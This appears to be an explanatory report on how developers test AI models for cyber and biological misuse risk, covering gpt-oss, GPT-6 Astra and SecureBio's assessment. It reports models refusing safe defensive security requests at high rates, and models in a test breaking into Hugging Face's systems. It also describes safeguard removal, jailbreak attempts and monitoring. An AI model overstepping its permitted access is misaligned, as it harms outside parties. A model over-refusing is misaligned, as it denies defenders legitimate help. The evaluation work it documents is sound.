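The third premise, that somebody else may do better, is the easiest to dispute. To assess misuse, a developer only needs to find what people could get out of a model, not everything it could possibly do. If the developer gets more from the model than any attacker could, the developer's score is an upper bound on what attackers could achieve. Developers also have large advantages, since they can test versions without safety training, modify the model and get help from the people who built it.

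Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with specialists and a large budget, whose abilities are secret and so hard for outsiders to judge. A capable state may also have little reason to try. If its own staff are better than the model, it can pursue its aims without it. It would have more reason to invest in a model that offered something new or made attacks much cheaper.

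However, a developer has little time for testing, and there may be many attackers. Even a developer that is better than a typical attacker may miss an improvement that one of them finds. Suppose, as an invented example, that each outside group has a one-in-200 chance of finding an improvement the developer missed. If ten groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 groups, it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

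The developer's advantages also depend on keeping the model's weights private. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can modify the model too.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of such models had mostly tested whether the released version refused unsafe requests. Those tests reveal little about a model that others can alter, so OpenAI altered gpt-oss-120b to find out whether an adversary could raise it to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would add much to what other open-weight models could already do.

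The imagined adversary was an expert in AI with strong computing systems, specialist material and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI played this role, using its own best methods to make versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and were as capable as it could make them in each field. It kept these versions private.

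OpenAI compared them with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. In biology, it also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Modified gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About level on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others | Never higher |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
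| Human experts | Better on some tests, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

One of the biology tests shows how misleading a released model's score can be. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused to answer, a safeguard that an adversary could remove. The modified version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

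In cybersecurity, the modifications made little difference. Scores on professional-level practice challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges at least once. An attacker with a private copy of the software might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

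OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the biology tests were designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that the results of the cybersecurity challenges are likely lower bounds. Both sets of results are lower bounds by Barnett and Thiergart's argument. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed the model's best performance, partly because they had limited specialist material and used fairly simple tools.

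### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its internal panel on severe risks, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified gpt-oss-120b was below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference version, published in 2026, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the net new harm would be limited.

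This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI modified its own model but not the other open-weight models. An adversary could have improved those too, so OpenAI probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to them.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High is harder to check. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. One recommendation was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

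This matters because o3 was close to the threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. An outsider can see from the published scores that gpt-oss did not generally outperform o3, but has to trust OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High.

The comparison with other open-weight models also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared the modified gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work and were competitive with it, so the same release would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues therefore warn developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical even if each one adds little to the last.

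### Why one test is weaker evidence for open weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't strengthen the safeguards on those copies or withdraw them, so it can't correct for a mistake in the original test.

A worst-case test that finds no dangerous capability also becomes less reassuring as tools and methods improve, although a positive finding remains valid. OpenAI's test shows what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The weights stay the same, but people can combine them with tools and methods from 2026 or 2030, much as better software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score.

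*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers must consider the many versions of a model that other people might make, and should treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before release. It adds that current safeguards inside open-weight models typically fail against the full range of changes people can make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models.

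*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have a similar problem, since many companies let customers adapt them. Researchers had removed the safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt. Restricting open-weight models would therefore leave part of the danger in place. This is a good reason to test adapted versions of closed models too. The two cases still differ, because a company can watch how customers adapt its closed model and stop them.

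A developer can also delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, an American company that has published open-weight models, proposes staged releases in which the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Outside testers given enough time and access in the early stages may find improvements that the developer missed, while it can still change its plans.

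### The Princeton study

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assumed an adversary with far less money than OpenAI's imagined adversary, which had millions of dollars. This one could use an H100, a powerful AI chip, for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36. By comparison, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. The adversary had no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and from feedback on whether it had succeeded.

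The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. They removed ten unsolvable exercises and divided the rest into 54 for development and 36 for the final test. The model initially averaged a 58 per cent success rate on the final test. Within the budget, the best method raised that rate by more than 40 per cent.

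The increase is relative, taking the success rate from 58 per cent to at least 81 per cent, or from about 21 of the 36 exercises to about 29.

The starting score and the improved score also measure slightly different things. The 58 per cent is the average result of a single attempt, while the largest gains came from settings in which an exercise counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Researchers call the second kind of score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. They usually run a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success:

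pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model succeeds in three of 12 attempts, its score for one attempt is 25 per cent. The same model's score for four attempts is 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent.

Whether the higher figure is realistic depends on the target. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can keep trying if they can return a system to its starting state or work on identical copies. But if earlier attempts affect how the system responds, for instance by locking an account after several wrong passwords, attackers have to improve the model beforehand. That takes more computing, so a small budget is most useful against targets that attackers can reset.

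Cybersecurity also gives unusually clear feedback. Wei explains in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't, and that the potential profit from crimes such as ransomware can justify further spending. In biology, a novice often can't tell which of several attempts is right. A pass@k score therefore better indicates what an attacker could achieve in cybersecurity than in biology, where the Princeton result may not hold.

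The study's final test also had only 36 exercises, and they were easy. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI left out high-school challenges because they no longer revealed much about cybersecurity risk. The result shows that someone can improve a model's performance cheaply, but not that $36 would make attacks on well-defended networks 40 per cent more successful.

### Why the gains were so different

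OpenAI used far more resources than the Princeton researchers but barely improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity, probably in part because it had already trained the model extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. Most of the model's remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

The scoring probably also explains part of the difference. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts, both before and after the modifications. Its starting score therefore already included the benefit of repeated attempts, which produced some of the gain in the Princeton study.

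How much an adversary can add to a published score therefore depends on how hard the testers have already tried to raise it. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. Their results show diminishing returns, so the increases need not continue indefinitely. Some testers already do part of this. Anthropic counted a task as solved if Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded within 30 attempts, and the British and American AI institutes allowed OpenAI's o1 ten attempts.

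Zhang cites related work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models succeed more often at cybersecurity tasks when testers let them process more text, and that many earlier tests had set the text limit too low.

### Stating which adversary a test represents

OpenAI's adversary could spend at least 25,000 times as much as Princeton's, although both studies are about determined attackers. Zhang, whose survey found that many safety policies describe attackers vaguely, proposed in 2026 that developers specify six attributes of an adversary before they design a test. His framework divides each attribute into four or five levels. The table applies the attributes to the two studies:

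| Attribute | OpenAI's adversary | Princeton's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Expert | Enough to use fairly simple methods |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | Able to gather specialist material | No outside help |
| Organisation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Equipment | Strong systems for training models | Eight chip-hours |
| Money | Millions of dollars for computing | Less than $36 for computing |
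| Time | Not stated | Not stated |

Filling in such a table makes omissions obvious. It also shows why a single scale from weak to strong is too crude. Zhang compares a radicalised graduate researcher, who knows biology but has little money and modest skill with AI, with a small criminal group that has money and technical skill but knows little about its target. Both might count as "moderately capable", but they would need different help from a model. The researcher would mainly want help with planning, so a suitable test would use trained biologists, while the criminals would want the model to fill gaps in their knowledge quickly.

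Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles in their safety policies and explain in each system card how the tests match them. An independent body would check this and keep a public register. A profile written in advance, like the outcome Active Site registered before its trial, would make it harder to reinterpret a result.

Developers' policies still fall short. Microsoft's says that testers should match the resources of the attackers it is concerned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a policy with this commitment 75 per cent for its approach to elicitation, but asked for more detail on those resources. Magic's policy is more specific and describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing. According to Zhang, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax mostly have not published such profiles,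 although they have the least control over a model after release.

A profile can't show how many people fit it, and a developer could choose a weak adversary to get a reassuring result. But readers could at least see the choice and object to it.

### Does worst-case testing overstate ordinary risk?

For a typical user, it clearly does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people lack the skill or the motive to remove a model's safeguards. Few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, and most have much less money than the adversary OpenAI imagined. Zhang estimates that modifying a model on a large scale costs between $1 million and $10 million. He also cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money.

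But the person who modifies an open-weight model doesn't have to be the one who misuses it. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already modified other open-weight models so that they don't refuse harmful requests, and published the results. The modification may also have a legitimate purpose. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model and then releases it, a scenario outside the scope of OpenAI's test. A terrorist group with $5,000 could download such a model for free, so the cost of past plots is a poor guide to how capable the group's model might be.

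"Worst case" in OpenAI's study means a strong adversary within certain limits, not the richest imaginable. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its chemical weapons programme.

Whether a worst-case score is the right measure depends on the decision. A company about to publish a model's weights has good reason to focus on the strongest plausible adversary, because a single success may give many people access to a dangerous version. To estimate everyday harm from a chatbot on its own servers, a company needs to know how many people try to misuse it and how often the safeguards stop them. Records of real misuse are more useful for that than a worst-case score.

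Developers could also report scores for several adversaries instead of one. Wei and colleagues plotted performance against spending on computing, and a developer could extend that curve from $36 to $50,000 and then to several million dollars. Ordinary criminals would be a concern if the score rose steeply at low spending, whereas if it rose only after the first million, the main concern would be states, rich organisations and anyone who might publish an improved model for others to use.

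## GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating

The adversary studies of 2025 measured hacking skill largely with capture-the-flag exercises. A year later, the best models solved nearly all such exercises, so a high score revealed little about how dangerous a model was. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The evidence included a perfect benchmark score, but OpenAI had also tested the model on a real browser and a real operating system, and it broke into both.

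### From puzzles to real software

Breaking into a computer system usually takes a vulnerability (a flaw in the software or its settings) and an exploit (a way of using that flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow). A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing the ability to find vulnerabilities with the ability to exploit them, because many tests measure only exploitation.

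Evaluators use four main kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into a small practice system and retrieve something hidden there | A realistic network, long chains of steps, defenders |
| Known-vulnerability benchmark | Trigger or exploit a flaw in real software, starting from a description of it | The search for the flaw, the surrounding network, defenders |
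| Cyber range | Work through a simulated network from one computer to the next | The first break-in, usually defenders, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Real-target test | Find and exploit flaws in current software, with none planted in advance | The organisation that runs the software and would respond to an attack |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from capture-the-flag exercises to cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

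Ghanem described ranges with defensive tools, but AISI said those in use in July 2026 still had none. They also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and models are not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert.

A range without defenders can greatly overstate the danger to one well-run company, and it is little guide to the danger from a campaign against many. As an invented example, suppose a model completes a 32-step range in 60 per cent of attempts, and that on a defended network each step carries a 5 per cent chance of an alert that ends the attack. The chance of avoiding every alert is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, so the model would succeed in only about 12 per cent of attempts. But someone who attacked 100 such networks could still expect about 12 successes.

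### Capability and risk

Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic, but they would still measure only capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability is one part of a risk assessment, which normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Whoever writes a benchmark chooses a hazard, and the score helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works.

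Attackers have more reason to adopt a model if it lowers their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new to defenders and how many more people can now attempt it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write such messages fluently and cheaply. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Criminals may therefore have been short of web addresses rather than well-written emails. Some scammers may also write implausible messages on purpose so that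 only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of fluency measures the wrong skill.

These figures predate the current generation of models, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the technology. Their argument also doesn't imply that capability scores always overstate risk. If a new model scores the same as its predecessor but costs a third as much per successful attack, attackers have more reason to use it, which the score doesn't reflect.

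### How quickly the tests saturated

When Lukošiūtė and Swanda published their paper in January 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises. By May 2026, models had reached or approached the maximum on most established tests:

| Test | Earlier result | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises | No successes before April 2025 | 73% (April 2026) |
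| Cybench, 35 capture-the-flag challenges | Claude Opus 4.5: 89% | 100% (April 2026) |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.6: 67% | 83% (April 2026) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 of 32 steps on average | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts (April 2026), then 6 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial equipment | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |

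Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. The model solved every Cybench challenge in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated too, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the intended flaw.

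Claude Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April was weak evidence of safety even at the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt hardly tested its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower.

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest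 tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

It did so with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, although AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore deliberately elicited less than the models' best performance so that it could compare them with older ones. Limiting tokens in this way is reasonable for tracking a trend, but not for ruling out that a model has reached a capability threshold.

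Saturation also hid differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored similarly on many older benchmarks, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Some comparisons also used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was in fact similar to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at three to 13 months for Claude Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5.

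David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that public cybersecurity benchmarks were already "useless" by late 2025. His company's AI agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. Slater sells an alternative to these benchmarks, but the scores support much of his complaint. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a shift in mid-2026 towards tests that use longer attacks in realistic environments and also measure the effort and cost involved.

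In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench, one of the replacements, among the new benchmarks that could still distinguish between the best models. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on it.

### GPT-6 Astra's automated tests

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) first announced on 7 August that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. OpenAI paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

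OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

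OpenAI had stopped using the capture-the-flag exercises and the benchmark it had used to assess the lower High level, because models had saturated both. One replacement was ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in a browser component that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running code it chooses, and OpenAI combines the results of five attempts. A model that demonstrates eight steps scores 50 per cent, but one that runs its own code gets full marks even if it skipped some steps. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

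OpenAI treated the perfect score with caution because the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered. This is poor evidence that it could exploit an unfamiliar flaw, but the remembered flaw would work just as well for a real attacker if the victim had not updated the software.

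To reduce this problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws in the same component, all of which became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days that were not deliberately included in the test.

ExploitGym leaves more room for improvement. It consists of 869 known vulnerabilities, and an attempt counts only if the model runs code on the target through the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The highest achievable score is probably well below 100 per cent. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws in a slightly larger version could be exploited in this way. If the same is true of the version OpenAI used, the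 model exploited roughly two-thirds of the flaws that could be exploited.

Other tests, including several by the security company Irregular, also showed large gains:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing 262 program files without the source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: attacking components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
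| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Evasion, part of Irregular's Atomic Challenges | 51% | 52% |

Evasion is the exception. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking into systems but no better at evading detection. Of the skills in this table, evasion is probably the most relevant to a network with active defenders, and an average across all the tests would hide the lack of improvement.

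FrontierCyber is the closest of these tests to a real attack, because nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on Easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's labels, which were based on predicted difficulty, do not match how difficult the challenges were for the models. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra, assuming the same price per token. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reasoning suggests that this saving could matter to attackers as much as the higher success rate.

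### Expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system

Most of the automated benchmarks start from a known flaw, whereas the first condition for Critical is about unknown ones. OpenAI therefore had its own experts run the model against widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 subagents (AI agents that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

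After 29 hours, the model had combined several zero-days in a browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer, outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. It also found several zero-days in the operating system and, within 12 hours, used what it had found to give an ordinary user account full control.

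An automated scorer might have counted the first browser attack as a success. The experts could recognise that the target was easier than intended and change the task, but this flexibility makes the result harder to repeat or compare. OpenAI also withheld the product names and details because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders have to trust its account.

The test conditions favored the model in some ways. It had the source code, although its SRE-Bench score suggests that it could often manage without it. Its target also did not change for more than a day, and nobody was watching for intruders. On the other hand, the model worked alone, and it might have got further with an expert suggesting ideas.

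OpenAI based the rating on all the evidence and did not say how much weight it gave each part. The expert-led tests probably mattered most, because they match the first condition far more closely than a perfect score on old flaws does. The zero-days from FrontierCyber and OpenAI's own benchmarks support their findings.

The evidence for "many" hardened systems is less complete. OpenAI described two successful expert-led attacks, while Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's browser test, for example, had the sandbox switched off. OpenAI's subagents and long running times may explain some of the difference, but neither company published enough detail to settle it. If the rating is wrong, it errs on the side of caution.

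### Safeguards and access

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient to release GPT-6 Astra publicly despite its Critical rating. The company had encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its development more strictly and held back some training runs.

Part of that work followed an incident in July 2026, when other OpenAI models running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a capability test can cause real harm if its environment isn't secure.

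OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that can block an answer as the model writes it. Other monitors look for signs that the model is acting beyond its instructions. Accounts that appear risky get a stricter version. On a static safeguard test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours the newer model because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past older models.

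Persistent attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the test left out the classifiers. OpenAI also tested the model against adaptive attackers, and counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

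The most sensitive uses were initially open only to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit with the standard safeguards, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. The capability tests therefore measure capabilities that most customers can't use unless they get around the safeguards or gain access to a trusted person's account.

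Such limits also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face responded to the July attack, leading models refused to help with important defensive work, and the company turned to open-weight models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests that ranged from explaining a flaw to exploiting it. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks.

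Restricting access may therefore delay misuse more than prevent it. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic faced a similar choice and chose differently, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance, which resembles OpenAI's first condition for Critical. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

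Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The assessment under that policy covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its cybersecurity skills, which the company assessed separately. OpenAI has a published threshold for cybersecurity, so outsiders can ask whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Anthropic's decision was stricter but was not based on such a threshold, so nobody can use it to predict what the company would do with the next model.

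Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Claude Mythos Preview but did not automatically block their requests, because it had vetted them and wanted them to work freely. OpenAI could not vet the general public, so it relied much more on refusals and blocking.

Both companies had moved beyond testing models with puzzles. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into exploits, without the browser's sandbox. The model succeeded far more reliably than earlier ones, but almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed these from the test, Claude Mythos Preview still did best, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had been wasting effort on those two flaws, which looked promising but which it couldn't exploit. The results of a test with 250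 attempts may thus depend on only two flaws, and a small change to the items can raise one model's score while making the task harder for another.

### Saturation as a warning

Slater's word "useless" fits if a test is meant to measure how dangerous the best models are. A score of 100 per cent on Cybench or ExploitBench doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability, and the older benchmarks did not show Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 when governments and companies wanted to know about it.

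A saturated test is arguably still useful, because a full score shows the developer that the test can no longer rule out a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for proof, because strong results and expert opinion meant that it couldn't rule out Critical. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about biology in 2025.

A perfect score on Cybench is only a rough warning of dangerous capability. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100 per cent, yet it had produced working exploits for the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer who treated a perfect score as a sign of critical capability would have given Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview the same rating, although they differed enormously in their ability to write working exploits. A perfect score is a good reason to start more expensive tests, but not to assign a particular capability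 level.

The warning is therefore useful only if harder tests are ready. OpenAI could run its expert-led tests within days because the real task, unlike making a biological virus, takes place on a computer. No one has an equally quick way to find out how a model would fare against a staffed security team. After its April tests, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, because undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

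## SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra before release

OpenAI ran many of the tests behind GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating itself. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, it again had an outside organisation, SecureBio, test for biological risk. SecureBio found a fault in the model's safeguards, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the public release.

### From first access to release

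SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. SecureBio published a summary of its assessment on 2 December.

Four days is enough time to run existing question sets and computer tasks, but not a laboratory trial like Active Site's. An outside tester that wants to influence a release on this schedule therefore has to rely largely on fixed tests, plus whatever its own experts can try by hand.

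OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. In its full technical report, SecureBio also compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

### Why SecureBio tested several versions

Like GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests (a model-level safeguard), and classifiers add a system-level safeguard. A customer who gets a refusal may not be able to tell which layer caused it.

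SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One, called "railfree", had neither layer of safeguards and was never meant for the public. It shows what someone might get if every safeguard failed. Others had only the classifiers switched off, so any refusal had to come from the model. The production versions had both layers, as an ordinary customer's version would.

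SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April had been narrower. SecureBio had the model for a week, with the biological filters off throughout, so the results did not show how well the filters worked.

### What each kind of test adds

SecureBio used four kinds of test. Its knowledge tests, which include the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), are the quickest to compare with human experts and earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the expert median on all of these tests. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and dangerous human pathogens, but worse on everyday molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in capability.

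Agent tasks measure whether a model can carry out a long piece of work. In ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. The railfree version scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across tasks, sometimes outperforming the published tool. In Advanced Screening Evasion, an agent tries to get past the checks that companies use to avoid selling dangerous DNA. The railfree version scored 69.8 per cent, slightly below the 72.8 per cent scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

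These results concern ability. To measure the model's willingness to comply, SecureBio ran BioTIER, a set of dangerous and harmless biology requests, and counted refusals. It also counted refusals on the screening task, so that task provided evidence about both ability and safeguards.

Finally, SecureBio's virologists questioned the model themselves to find out what it knew about research with dangerous uses and whether it would answer high-risk questions. An expert can follow up on a suspicious answer or notice a danger that no one thought to put in a benchmark.

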